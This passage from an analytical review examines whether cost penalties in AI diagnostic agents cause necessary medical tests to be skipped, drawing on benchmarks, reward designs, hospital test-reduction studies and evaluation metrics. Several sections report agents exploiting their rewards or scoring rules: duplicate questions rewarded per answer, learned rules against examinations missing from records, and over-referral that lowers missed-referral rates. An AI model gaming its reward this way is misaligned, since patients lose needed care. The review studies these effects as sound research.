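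The plain models had instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost. GPT-4o still spent only about a third as much as o3 and was right far less often. Nori and colleagues call this kind of saving a false economy. They think weaker models consider fewer diseases and so never order the tests that would confirm or exclude the ones they missed.

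That would be under-ordering without any cost penalty. But o3 is also the stronger model, and the comparison doesn't show what GPT-4o would have concluded from the results of the tests o3 ordered, so missing tests may explain most of the 29-point gap or only a little of it.

### The same model with and without a budget

MAI-DxO, which Nori and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little. The system doesn't retrain the model, so prices affect it only through its instructions. In the version with a budget, the panel also sees its running total and the estimated cost of each proposed test, and can cancel an order.

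With o3 as the underlying model, the budget halved the cost and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, or about six patients. Chance could produce a difference that small, but accuracy fell further as the researchers tightened the budget. A price can evidently reduce testing and accuracy without any training. If the two-point difference is accurate, each extra correct diagnosis in the version without a budget cost about $117,000. The reward in the earlier example of a $400 test valued a correct diagnosis at $10,000, so it would strongly favour the budget.

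MAI-DxO with a budget also spent less than plain GPT-4o and was right in about 30 more cases per 100. GPT-4o therefore spent enough in total to solve many of the cases it missed. It may have ordered the wrong tests or misread the results.

Sometimes a question makes a test unnecessary. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Plain o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and other tests for $3,431, and gave the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser first, confirmed the answer with a blood test for toxic alcohols, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Counting the missing MRI as under-ordering would wrongly rate MAI-DxO's work-up as the worse of the two.

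SDBench includes no healthy patients or patients with harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms and don't know whether MAI-DxO's results would hold in everyday practice.

### General practice with six actions

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more ordinary consultations, using 2,428 records from general practice. A language model plays the patient, who may be impatient, forgetful or confused. The system under test can ask a question, examine the patient, order a test, diagnose, treat or refer. A consultation should end with treatment by the general practitioner or referral to a specialist or emergency department. Two senior physicians checked which of these each patient needed.

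Test prices come from public American fee schedules. A blood count costs $30, a CT scan $500 and an MRI $700, while physical examinations are free. Chen and colleagues first ran existing models without training them on these prices. The prompt still put some pressure on the models to save by instructing them to be "cost-conscious and safety-first" and not to collect evidence indefinitely.

The ten-turn limit adds to the pressure to order fewer tests. An average record contains 4.1 examination findings and 2.9 test results. Requesting them one at a time would take seven turns, and diagnosing and treating would take two more, leaving one turn for talking to the patient. Each test therefore uses a tenth of the consultation, whether it is a blood count or an MRI scan.

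Chen and colleagues also varied which actions the models had to perform themselves. If a model could not order tests, for example, it received the results at the start. When the models had to order the tests, their diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points when they had to question the patient.

The researchers attribute these drops to the task's greater complexity. But a model can't see the result of a test it doesn't order, so skipped tests probably account for part of the 7.0 points. This is the benchmark's best evidence that models without a trained cost penalty miss useful tests, but it is indirect because the reported results include dollars spent and wrong decisions, not omitted tests.

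### Spending and missed referrals

The table shows six of the 16 models in the main comparison. A missed referral means the model failed to refer a patient who needed a referral. The next column gives the share of patients the model did not treat but a general practitioner could have.

| Model | Diagnostic accuracy (%) | Missed referrals (%) | Treatable patients not treated (%) | Average test cost |
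|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7 | 40.3 | 71.8 | $34 |
| DoctorAgent-RL | 41.0 | 89.1 | 81.0 | $89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1 | 51.2 | 38.4 | $147 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 27.8 | $253 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 89.6 | 21.1 | $445 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 54.7 | 52.8 | $473 |

Kimi K2.6 spent the least on tests and had the second-lowest rate of missed referrals, but it achieved this by referring very freely. Chen and colleagues found that it needlessly referred 71.8% of the treatable patients. Qwen2.5-72B spent 14 times as much on tests and still missed more than half of the required referrals. Across all 16 models, the correlation between spending and missed referrals was about 0.24. If anything, models that spent more missed slightly more referrals, but 16 models are too few to distinguish this from no relationship.

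Kimi's low spending isn't necessarily under-ordering, since a specialist runs the remaining tests after a referral. Ordering more tests can even be a mistake. One patient had bloody stools, and an examination found an irregular mass in the rectum. Qwen2.5-7B ordered further tests, diagnosed cancer and tried to treat it in general practice, although the patient needed an urgent referral.

The referral figures are also a doubtful measure of safety. Referring patients at random would give two error rates that add up to 100%. The sum is 90% for GPT-5.4 and 112% for Kimi, and no model in the main comparison gets below 89%, so even the best were only slightly better than random at choosing whom to refer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the referral norms of particular institutions, and some of the apparent errors may reflect local custom. The lack of a link between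 spending and referrals is therefore good evidence against judging safety by cost, but we can learn little from it about how many necessary tests each model skipped.

### DoctorAgent-RL learned to ask and diagnose

DoctorAgent-RL's low spending is easier to explain, because the model could not order tests during training. It could only ask a question or give a diagnosis. In *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it from Qwen2.5-7B, first by imitation of 1,000 consultations and then by GRPO with a simulated patient.

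Two parts of its reward were

$$5\,(F_{\text{diagnosis}} + F_{\text{recommendation}}) + \sum_t r_t$$

where each F is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the wording matches the reference answer. The term r is 1 for each question that the patient answers and −2 for each one that the patient refuses to answer. A third part rewarded the policy for following the rules of the consultation. Ten answered questions were thus worth as much as a perfect diagnosis with perfect advice. Feng and colleagues also gave each training consultation a random limit on its length, which put the policy under time pressure but did not put a price on tests.

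Some patients can be diagnosed by asking questions alone. In a small trial with 20 real patients, DoctorAgent-RL's diagnosis exactly matched the reference diagnosis for 70%. DoctorAgent-RL's accuracy was 41.0% on the general-practice benchmark, where many patients needed more than questions.

DoctorAgent-RL's starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, was about as accurate (40.4%) but spent $445 per patient, compared with $89 for DoctorAgent-RL. Training cut spending by 80% even though it put no price on tests. If the reward had included a cost penalty, anyone comparing the model before and after training would have wrongly attributed the whole reduction to that penalty.

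Chen and colleagues blame the restricted set of actions. This seems right, because the same starting model still spent about $435 after they trained it with all six actions available. But the training data and rewards also differed, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

DoctorAgent-RL also asked an average of 3.46 duplicate questions per consultation, which took up 36.7% of its turns. Chen and colleagues think it kept asking questions to make up for the evidence that tests would have provided. The reward for answered questions may have contributed, although Feng and colleagues intended the penalty for refused questions to prevent repetition.

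Many of its consultations probably never reached a decision. Its two error rates add up to 170%, far worse than random referral, and it averaged 9.44 of the ten available turns. The most likely explanation is that consultations that ran out of turns counted as errors in both columns. If so, Kimi's 71.8% may also include some unfinished consultations, since Kimi averaged 8.74 turns.

### Paying for tests that return nothing

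Like Wu and Rus's benchmark, Med-Inquire charges for tests that return no result. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) built it from 915 published cases and describe it in *EvoClinician*. If a case file doesn't answer a question about symptoms or history, a simulated patient makes up a plausible answer, but if the file lacks a test result, the system receives the message "not available".

Every turn has a basic charge, and each test adds its own. In the sample price list, a blood count costs 15 arbitrary units and a head CT costs 1,200. Unlisted tests incur a default charge. One sample log entry shows the full 1,200-unit charge for a head CT that was "not available". Questions about the patient's history always get an answer, but tests may not return a result, so a system can learn to prefer questions for reasons that would not apply in a clinic.

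EvoClinician, the system that He and colleagues tested on this benchmark, learns without changing the weights of its language model. After each case, one model grades every action for usefulness and cost, and another revises the written instructions for the next case. In one example, a 36-year-old woman had suffered from dizziness and vomiting for 18 years. The system requested a neurological examination, which is routine for such symptoms, but the file did not contain one. The grader marked the request as inefficient, and the revised instructions prohibited requests for examinations "that are not recorded". A doctor can't know beforehand what a record will omit. Because of a gap in one file, the system learned to skip an examination that later patients may need.

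He and colleagues also ran a version whose grader ignored cost. Average cost rose from 1,275 to 1,510 units, and the average diagnostic grade fell from 59.8 to 58.6 out of 100. As with the penalties in LA-CDM and CDPR, considering cost did not visibly harm diagnosis on average. However, the basic instructions were to keep cost as low as reasonable, so the system was probably under some pressure to save even when the grader ignored cost.

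### Stopping early when the reward favours more questions

A policy can also gather too little information because it has failed to learn what its reward favours. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, kept the price of information fixed and changed other parts of the reward. Their simulated patients have findings that are either present or absent, and the final reward is

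$$R = U - 0.03\,n$$

where U is the value of the chosen action for that patient and n is the number of findings requested. Because the simulator's probabilities are known, the researchers could calculate the best possible strategy exactly.

Murphy and Saenz trained a small medical language model by GRPO. With this reward alone, the model often committed to an action too early, sometimes after a single question. They then added credit during training for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition, and kept the price at 0.03. In the diagnostic task, this credit improved the average result across three training runs. It also prevented the collapse on high-risk patients that had occurred without it.

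In one example, a high-risk patient has abdominal pain. The best possible strategy requests four findings, for a total penalty of 0.12, and then chooses emergency treatment. The policy trained without the extra credit stopped after one finding. The same reward function applied to both strategies, so the penalty did not make stopping early the best-scoring choice.

Another result gives more reason to suspect the penalty. When Murphy and Saenz started with a model that already gathered information carefully, training raised its average reward by reducing the number of questions it asked, but results for high-risk patients got worse. The penalty of 0.03 per question is an obvious incentive to ask fewer, but a run without it would be needed to confirm that it was the cause. The evidence on high-risk patients is also thin, since the main test sets include only two in the diagnostic task and seven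 in a medication refill task.

### Isolating the penalty's effect

To test whether a penalty causes omissions, researchers would train two copies of the same model on the same cases, one with λ at zero and one with λ above zero. Both copies need the same available actions, turn limit and treatment of missing results. Their instructions should not mention cost, because that would push even the copy with λ at zero to spend less. Each version needs several training runs, because results can vary greatly between runs. The LA-CDM and CDPR experiments come close to this design, although CDPR's instructions discouraged extra tests throughout.

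Comparing the two trained copies shows the penalty's effect. Suppose the starting model orders five tests per patient, the copy trained without a penalty orders three, and the penalised copy orders two and a half. Testing has fallen by two and a half tests per patient, but the penalty accounts for only half a test of that drop. If both trained copies skip the second troponin test in a patient with an intermediate first value, lowering λ is unlikely to bring it back.

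## Real clinics: what happened when test ordering was reduced

Hospitals have long tried to cut test orders without learned policies, mostly by teaching doctors or showing them alerts. These efforts show how much testing doctors can drop and how well a hospital would detect it if they dropped too much, but they can't isolate the effect of a cost penalty.

### An education programme in intensive care

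An intensive care unit in Bordeaux cut its laboratory tests by more than half. *The sustainable impact of an educational approach to improve the appropriateness* (Clouzeau, Caujolle and colleagues, 2019) compares two 12-bed units of the same department from 2010 to 2013. Unit A introduced an educational programme in 2011, and unit B was the control. In unit A, senior doctors supervised junior doctors' orders, residents had to answer questions such as "Do I really need it?", and the team discussed test orders on its daily rounds. The supervision ended in 2012, and in 2013 the researchers only observed.

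| Year | Unit A, tests per patient-day | Unit B, tests per patient-day | Unit A, cost per patient-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (baseline) | 37.3 | 31.9 | €239 |
| 2011 (programme) | 15.2 | 29.5 | €104 |
| 2012 (no supervision) | 19.3 | 27.7 | €145 |
| 2013 (last seven months) | 26.0 | 27.5 | €182 |

Testing in unit A fell by 59% in the first year and then rose gradually, but it was still 30% below baseline in 2013. Lower prices explain a little of the saving. For example, the charge for a blood count fell from €9.18 to €8.64 in 2011.

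The doctors cut some tests much more than others. They split up the standard panels, so they had to decide on each electrolyte separately. Laboratory glucose tests then fell by 84% and troponin tests by 66%, but potassium tests fell by only 20% and blood counts by 26%. The doctors can't have based these cuts on price, because glucose was the cheapest test on the list.

Clouzeau and colleagues chose encouragement over penalties for over-ordering because they feared that being too strict would cause more adverse events. They also avoided stressing money, partly because an earlier study found that telling intensive care doctors the price of tests did not change how many they ordered. The study is therefore good evidence that doctors could do without many tests when they chose which to drop, but much weaker evidence about a policy that drops tests because each one reduces its reward.

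### How much harm the Bordeaux study could have detected

During the programme, the team checked twice a day for complications of missed tests, namely heart rhythm problems that required urgent correction of potassium or calcium, and seizures caused by abnormal calcium or sodium. They saw no significant adverse events. Transfers to the cardiac intensive care unit, a possible sign of heart attacks diagnosed late, did not change. Mortality in unit A was 22% among 875 patients in 2010 and 20% among 883 patients in 2011.

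These numbers rule out a disaster but not a moderate harm. The 95% confidence interval for the change in mortality runs from a fall of about 5.8 percentage points to a rise of about 1.8, and a rise of 1.8 points would mean 16 more deaths among the 883 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase, the study would have needed a rise of about six points, or roughly 50 deaths. Seeing no complications in 883 patients is also compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 300. (These are calculations from the published figures, and they treat the two years as otherwise comparable. The paper gives no mortality for unit B that could show whether death rates were changing anyway.)

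The people who cut the tests also looked for the complications, and their list covered mainly electrolyte problems. Clouzeau and colleagues concede that they can't exclude delayed diagnoses of heart attack or acute kidney injury. They consider late detection of kidney injury unlikely because, they say, the unit measured creatinine once a day. But they report 0.77 creatinine tests per patient-day during the programme, so nobody measured it on at least 23% of patient-days.

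Unit A removed 59% of its tests, a cut large enough to call for some caution. *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests* cites estimates that up to 25% to 50% of inpatient tests are medically unnecessary. Unit A may have started with an unusually high share of unnecessary tests, or it may have dropped some useful ones without visible consequences.

### Alerts that discourage repeat tests

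*SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine learning system that predicts when a patient's next blood count will be stable and shows the doctor an alert discouraging a repeat test. A randomised pilot covered 9,270 admissions to eight acute care units in two hospitals from August 2024 to March 2025. In the 52 hours after an alert, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts, compared with 1.82 in the control group, a 15% reduction.

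Liang and colleagues report no adverse effect on the secondary safety outcomes. A randomised comparison is better evidence than Bordeaux's before-and-after figures, but it can still miss rare harms. If the admissions were split evenly and 1% of control patients had a serious event, the pilot would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 1.7%. The actual chance was probably lower, because an alert can affect only the patients for whom it appears.

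SmartAlert's model is trained to forecast results without reinforcement learning, so it receives no reward for a diagnosis or penalty for a test. The doctor makes the final decision. SmartAlert could still contribute to under-ordering if it wrongly forecast a stable result, or if its definition of "stable" were too broad. One lesson Liang and colleagues draw is that clinicians should help define acceptable behaviour for the model.

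Other alerts use fixed rules. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes a randomised trial at UCLA of an alert against repeating HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, within 30 days. A repeat that soon is generally not needed, so the risk of discouraging a necessary test is small. The risk is greater for blood counts, because bleeding can make yesterday's value useless.

Hospitals sometimes count the savings from reduced testing before checking that it is safe. In *A Campus Wide Best Practice Advisory to Reduce Potentially Unnecessary CBCS*, Saxena, Yang and colleagues describe an alert at New York University that reduced blood counts, but they leave it to future work to determine whether quality of care was maintained.

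The consequences of a model's error depend on what happens to the patients it doesn't select. *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care* proposes models that automatically order tests for some children in an emergency department. The models could speed up care for 22.3% of patients, and the rest would see a doctor as usual. If a model doesn't select a child who needs a test, the doctor can still order it, but there is no such backup when a policy replaces the usual decision.

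### Less testing for chest pain

There is some direct evidence that doctors can safely skip tests for patients with chest pain and a low risk of heart disease. Reinhardt, Lin and colleagues reanalysed data from a randomised trial of emergency patients at low or intermediate risk, comparing those who had non-invasive heart tests after a clinical evaluation with those who had the evaluation alone. Patients without the extra tests had shorter stays, less radiation and lower costs, with no difference in missed acute coronary syndromes, major cardiac events or return visits. Because this was a secondary analysis, the untested patients may have been healthier to begin with.

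Trials of this kind also need to be large. *The HEART Pathway Randomized Controlled Trial One-year Outcomes* (2019) reports on 282 patients, split about evenly between usual care and a risk score with two troponin measurements. Even if a group of 141 had no cardiac events, the true rate could be as high as 2%, twice the miss rate that most emergency clinicians consider acceptable.

### Finding the patients who should have been tested

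Studies of test reduction start from the tests that doctors order, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer also looked at the patients doctors didn't test. Their main data cover 246,265 emergency visits to a large American teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. They counted a patient as tested if, within ten days, the patient had a stress test or a cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the heart's arteries. Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery.

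Over-testing was easier to show than under-testing, because tested patients have results. The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using only information available at the start of the visit, and checked its predictions on patients who were not in the training data. On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which many health systems would accept. But the fifth of tests with the lowest predicted risk cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved, and 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

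The untested patients had no test results, and the researchers could not assume that the model's predictions for them were right. If they were, testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced ten times as many positive results as doctors had found, which is implausible. Doctors have information that the model lacks. When the researchers added electrocardiogram readings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

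They therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and late diagnoses of a blocked artery or heart damage among untested patients in the next 30 days. They confirmed the diagnoses with troponin results. If doctors had good private reasons to consider these patients safe, such events should have been rare. Clinical decision rules recommend considering a test when the risk of an event is above 2%.

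Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had an event, so testing everyone would make no sense. But the rate was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group. These two groups made up 0.9% of untested patients, so a hospital that tracked only the overall rate could easily overlook them. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers could count non-fatal events only if the patient came back to the same health system.

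Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded patients aged 80 or over and those with a poor prognosis, because doctors might have recognised the danger but considered such patients too frail for treatment. They then looked at high-risk patients who had not even had an electrocardiogram, which is cheap, harmless and standard whenever a doctor suspects a heart problem. The event rate among them was still 4.3%. Doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in many of these patients.

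The last piece of evidence is a natural experiment. A patient's arrival time determines which staff are on shift, and some shifts test more than others. Among patients with high predicted risk, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts had one-year mortality about 2.5 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly a third. This is not a randomised trial, and it assumes that shifts affect long-term health only through testing. Still, the result makes it much harder to argue that the missing tests would have been useless.

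Across all patients, however, the higher-testing shifts had no statistically significant effect on health. A comparison of average outcomes alone would have made the extra tests look wasted. The mortality figures from Bordeaux have the same limitation.

### Which tests disappear when doctors test less

Doctors who tested less cut testing by almost the same proportion for high-risk patients as for low-risk ones, rather than dropping the least useful tests first. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared the highest-testing quarter of shifts with the lowest. The testing rate fell from 3.0% to 0.4% for the lowest-risk patients, a cut of 87%, and from 32.3% to 5.8% for the highest-risk patients, a cut of 82%. A similar pattern appeared across hospitals in national Medicare data.

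They favour the explanation that doctors misjudge risk. Doctors under pressure to test less will drop the tests that look least valuable to them, and some of those are very valuable. They find that doctors rely on too few variables and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain, so high-risk patients without typical symptoms are easy to miss. A cost penalty would have a similar effect on a learned policy with poor risk estimates, because raising λ would remove the tests that the policy undervalues along with the wasteful ones.

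Financial incentives for doctors may be the closest human equivalent of a reward. *Physician payment models and cardiac imaging in patients at low cardiovascular risk* reports that 18.6% of low-risk patients seen by salaried cardiologists in Alberta had heart imaging, compared with 73.3% of those seen by cardiologists paid per service. For internal medicine specialists, the figures were 4.4% and 21.4%. Doctors who choose different forms of payment may also see different patients, so payment may not explain the whole gap. All the patients were at low risk, so the figures can't show whether salaried doctors test too few high-risk patients.

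In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's conservative simulation of better-targeted testing, the number of tests fell by 47%, but 29% of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors currently don't test. A system that could only remove tests from doctors' orders would leave those patients untested.

### Reinforcement learning and real patients

None of the prospective trials above used a test-ordering policy trained by reinforcement learning. The intensive care policies described earlier have been evaluated only on past records. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2025 that previous approaches, both rule-based and learned, face problems that prevent their use in real clinics. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* likewise lists machine learning among future interventions. The nearest case is the small trial of DoctorAgent-RL, but that system could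 not order tests.

No study discussed so far traces harm in a real patient to a cost penalty. This statement rests on searches of PubMed, preprints and the web for trials of tools that reduce repeat testing and for follow-ups to the heart attack study. The searches did not cover news reports and did not specifically target deployed reinforcement learning or injuries caused by a cost penalty, so they could have missed a deployment or an incident. Even if a complete search found no injuries, that would be weak evidence of safety if hardly any patients had been exposed to such a policy.

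## Measures that reveal skipped necessary tests

Comparing a penalised policy with an unpenalised copy is useful only if researchers measure something that changes when a policy skips necessary tests. Average accuracy and average cost often don't change. Several other measures are better indicators, although a policy that tests too little can still score well on most of them.

### Cost per correct diagnosis

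This measure divides what a policy spends by how often it is right:

$$\text{cost per correct diagnosis} = \frac{\text{average cost per patient}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

A policy that spends $300 per patient and is right 60% of the time costs $500 per correct diagnosis. This figure includes the cost of the tests that led to wrong diagnoses, but no other costs of those diagnoses.

Ma and colleagues report the measure for GPT-4o on the NEJM image cases:

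| How GPT-4o gathered evidence | Accuracy (%) | Average cost | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested nothing | 20.7 | $0 | $0 |
| Chose for itself, with prompts to reflect | 21.8 | $362 | $1,662 |
| Chose for itself | 23.2 | $393 | $1,699 |
| Chose for itself, with three worked examples | 25.3 | $433 | $1,714 |
| Received everything | 46.7 | $1,125 | $2,411 |

Ranking the methods in the table by cost per correct diagnosis reverses their ranking by accuracy, and no method can score better on this measure than one that requests nothing. When GPT-4o chose what to request, it stopped early in every case and would have been right for 232 of 1,000 patients. With all the evidence, it would have been right for 467, yet it looks $712 worse per correct diagnosis.

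The reason is that the measure is an average. A further test raises it whenever

$$\frac{\text{extra cost}}{\text{extra accuracy}} > \frac{\text{current cost}}{\text{current accuracy}}$$

Patients whom a policy can diagnose without tests lower the right-hand side, so almost any test for a harder patient looks like poor value. In the earlier example of a rare disease and a $400 test, testing nobody costs $0 per correct diagnosis, while testing everyone costs $400 but finds all 200 sick patients.

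The left-hand side, usually called the incremental cost, is more useful. Moving from no evidence to the evidence GPT-4o chose costs $393 and raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, or about $15,700 per additional correct diagnosis. Moving from no evidence to all of it costs about $4,300 per additional correct diagnosis, so by this calculation stopping early was worse value. The $15,700 is very rough because the 2.5-point gain could be due to chance, but a smaller true gain would make stopping early even worse value.

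A good policy can also have a low cost per correct diagnosis. In the eye cases of Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 52.9% of the time when it chose which evidence to gather, at $222 per correct diagnosis, and 41.2% of the time when given all the evidence, at $1,384. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, but there is no sign that stopping early reduced accuracy. The cost per correct diagnosis is lower with early stopping in both datasets, so readers can't use it to tell whether stopping early did harm.

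### Early stopping and the benefit captured

The early-stopping rate is the share of patients for whom a policy commits to a diagnosis while more evidence is available. It is not a reliable measure of under-ordering. In the NEJM results, it is 100% when GPT-4o chooses which evidence to request and 0% when the model receives all of it. But it is also 0% for the method that requests nothing, presumably because that method never decides to stop. The rate is also 100% in the eye cases, where stopping early did no visible harm.

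Ma and colleagues note that the rate describes behaviour, not correctness. It is more informative when researchers also check which early stops ended in errors. Ma and colleagues sorted 48 of their trained network's errors by hand and attributed 14 to committing too soon.

They also report a number called acquisition efficiency. For GPT-4o choosing for itself, the published values match this formula:

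$$\text{benefit captured} = \frac{Q_{\text{policy}} - Q_{\text{no evidence}}}{Q_{\text{all evidence}} - Q_{\text{no evidence}}}$$

Q is the average of one divided by the rank of the true diagnosis. In the NEJM cases, Q was 0.463 with no evidence, 0.484 with GPT-4o's choices and 0.665 with everything. Early stopping therefore captured about 10% of the available benefit for 35% of the cost. (The published values for the trained network don't fit the formula, so the researchers may have calculated the number differently.)

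This measure detects the failure that cost per correct diagnosis misses, but it is reliable only if the diagnosing model can use all the evidence. In the eye cases, where full evidence seems to have made GPT-4o's diagnoses worse, early stopping scores 1.32, as if it had captured more than the full benefit of testing. The ratio is also unstable when full evidence adds little, because the denominator is then close to zero.

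### Test precision and recall

The measures so far depend on the final diagnosis. Test precision and recall compare the orders themselves with a reference list:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{ordered tests on the list}}{\text{all ordered tests}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{ordered tests on the list}}{\text{all tests on the list}}$$

If the list has eight tests and a policy orders five, four of them on the list, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. A policy that skips tests tends to have low recall, though its precision may be high.

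*MedAction* took a medical language model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on 32,681 examples of step-by-step diagnosis. Two other models had produced the examples by working through simulated patients built from published case reports. The paper then tested the trained model on an existing benchmark, MedR-Bench, and on 300 new cases of rare disease.

| Test set and model | Precision | Recall | Diagnostic accuracy |
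|---|---|---|---|
| MedR-Bench, before training | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| MedR-Bench, after training | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Rare diseases, before training | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Rare diseases, after training | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

On MedR-Bench, the untrained model left out almost two thirds of the listed tests. Training corrected much of this, but precision fell slightly, so precision alone would have hidden the improvement. This training did not penalize the cost of tests, so low recall, like a low test count, does not show that a cost penalty caused the under-ordering.

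The extra tests probably explain only part of the gain in accuracy, because the training examples also showed the model how to interpret results. Recall and accuracy were only loosely connected across other models in the same comparison. GPT-5.4's recall on MedR-Bench (0.56) was slightly lower than the trained model's, but its accuracy (0.81) was higher. OpenAI's o3-mini had lower recall than Qwen-QwQ (0.42 against 0.49) but higher accuracy (0.71 against 0.66).

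The larger problem is the reference list, which here contains the tests documented in a case report. According to *MedAction*, such a list can include redundant tests and tests for managing a disease the doctors had already diagnosed. It can also omit reasonable tests, so a policy's precision falls when it orders them.

Suppose a patient with chest pain has an intermediate first troponin value, and the record lists an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, a chest X-ray, a cholesterol panel and a thyroid test. One policy skips the cholesterol panel and the thyroid test. Another skips the electrocardiogram and the second troponin test. Both have a recall of 4/6, or 0.67, but only the second puts the patient in danger.

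Calculating recall only over necessary tests solves this problem. If the guideline requires the electrocardiogram and both troponin tests, the first policy has a recall of 3/3 and the second has 1/3. Ji and colleagues calculated recall this way using their clinical rules, which cover only some of the tests patients need.

High recall of necessary tests can hide how many patients miss one. If each patient needs three tests and the policy orders each one with an independent 90% probability, about 27% of patients miss at least one, so the share of patients who miss a necessary test is more informative than the share of tests missed. Recall also ignores timing unless the standard sets a deadline. Without one, a second troponin test ordered a day late would count as a success.

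Recall can also depend on the scoring rules and the policy's instructions. In *MedAction*, a language model decides whether an order matches an item on the list, and a general order such as a brain MRI counts for each specific MRI sequence listed. In a later reinforcement learning experiment in the paper, the instructions state that a focused work-up usually takes two to four tests. Training cases document an average of 5.4 tests, so a policy that stopped after four tests that each matched one item could reach a recall of only about 0.74 on an average case.

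### Errors among all patients and among decided patients

A system that can hand difficult patients to a clinician has two error rates. Error mass is the share of all patients whom the system misdiagnoses. Selective error is the share misdiagnosed among only the patients the system diagnoses itself.

$$\text{error mass} = \frac{\text{wrong automatic diagnoses}}{\text{all patients}} \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{\text{wrong automatic diagnoses}}{\text{patients decided automatically}}$$

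If a system diagnoses 600 of 1,000 patients and gets 30 wrong, its error mass (errors as a share of all patients) is 3% and its selective error (errors as a share of patients diagnosed) is 5%. If a second system diagnoses all 1,000 and gets 45 wrong, both of its rates are 4.5%. The second system has a lower selective error but misdiagnoses 15 more patients.

Wu and Rus report error mass because, they argue, deferring more patients does not in itself lower it. This is true if the system would have diagnosed the additional patients correctly. But a system that deferred every patient would have an error mass of zero, so readers also need the deferral rate to interpret the measure.

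Their results for 367 emergency patients with abdominal pain also show that error mass can fall without a change in testing. When the program stopped testing by its own rule and diagnosed everyone, it misdiagnosed 113 patients (30.8%). Another version stopped at the same point but deferred patients when its confidence was low. Selective error fell to 23.2% and error mass to 18.0% (66 patients), while the average number of tests stayed at 1.53.

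The second version deferred 83 patients but otherwise made the same diagnoses, so without deferral it would have misdiagnosed 47 of them and correctly diagnosed 36. Deferring them is an improvement if clinicians can see them promptly, but it doesn't show that the program had ordered the right tests. Neither error rate includes harm to deferred patients who wait too long.

A system can also lower its missed-referral rate by referring too freely, as Kimi K2.6 did in the general-practice benchmark.

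### Sensitivity by disease and patient group

Error mass gives the same weight to a missed appendicitis and a missed stomach bug. Sensitivity for a single disease is

$$\text{sensitivity}_k = \frac{\text{patients with disease } k \text{ whom the policy diagnoses correctly}}{\text{all patients with disease } k}$$

Wu and Rus report sensitivity averaged over nine diagnoses, all weighted equally. From the initial presentation alone, their program was right about 71.7% of patients, but its average sensitivity was 62.1%, so it did better on common diagnoses than on uncommon ones. The average can still hide a diagnosis that the program nearly always misses, and Wu and Rus say that failures in particular diagnoses rule out any claim of safety for subgroups.

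Reporting each dangerous disease separately solves that problem but requires many patients. If a policy finds all 15 patients with a disease, its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 82%. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, researchers would need about 300 patients with the disease and no misses. If 2% of patients have the disease, the test set would need about 15,000 patients.

Researchers can reduce that number by collecting cases of the diseases they worry about. The rare-disease set in *MedAction* is an example. Its cases average 6.8 rounds of testing with 1.9 tests per round, compared with 4.5 rounds and 1.6 tests in MedR-Bench, so too little testing should do more damage there. The trained model was five percentage points less accurate on the rare diseases than on MedR-Bench, while GPT-5.4 did about equally well on both. Such a set can't measure false alarms in healthy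 patients.

A policy may also under-order mainly for certain groups of patients. Ma and colleagues report that their network was correct for 51.2% of 42 patients under 18, 58.9% of 98 adults under 65 and 54.7% of 60 older patients. The margin of error for the 42 children is about 15 points, so the differences may be due to chance.

The figures also need checking, because the breakdowns by age, sex and type of case imply different overall accuracies: 56.0%, 57.6% and 58.4%. Each breakdown adds up to 200 patients, so the three accuracies should be equal if they cover the same patients.

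Accuracy can be low in one group because its cases are harder, because the model misinterprets the test results or because the policy skips necessary tests. Researchers can separate the last explanation from the others by reporting the share of patients in each group who missed a necessary test. They should also group patients by predicted risk, because the untested patients in the most danger can be a small share of the total. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's hospital data, they made up less than 1% of untested patients.

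### Physician ratings

Where no guideline specifies which tests are necessary, a physician can review the work-up. *MedAction* reports that one licensed clinician assessed 300 work-ups, produced by three models on 100 rare-disease cases, without knowing which model produced each one. The scores below appear to be percentages of the tests ordered, except for the last row, which appears to count cases.

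| Clinician's rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate tests | 39.9 | 66.5 |
| Redundant tests | 49.1 | 18.4 |
| Safe tests | 89.6 | 89.0 |
| Good order of tests | 22 | 49 |

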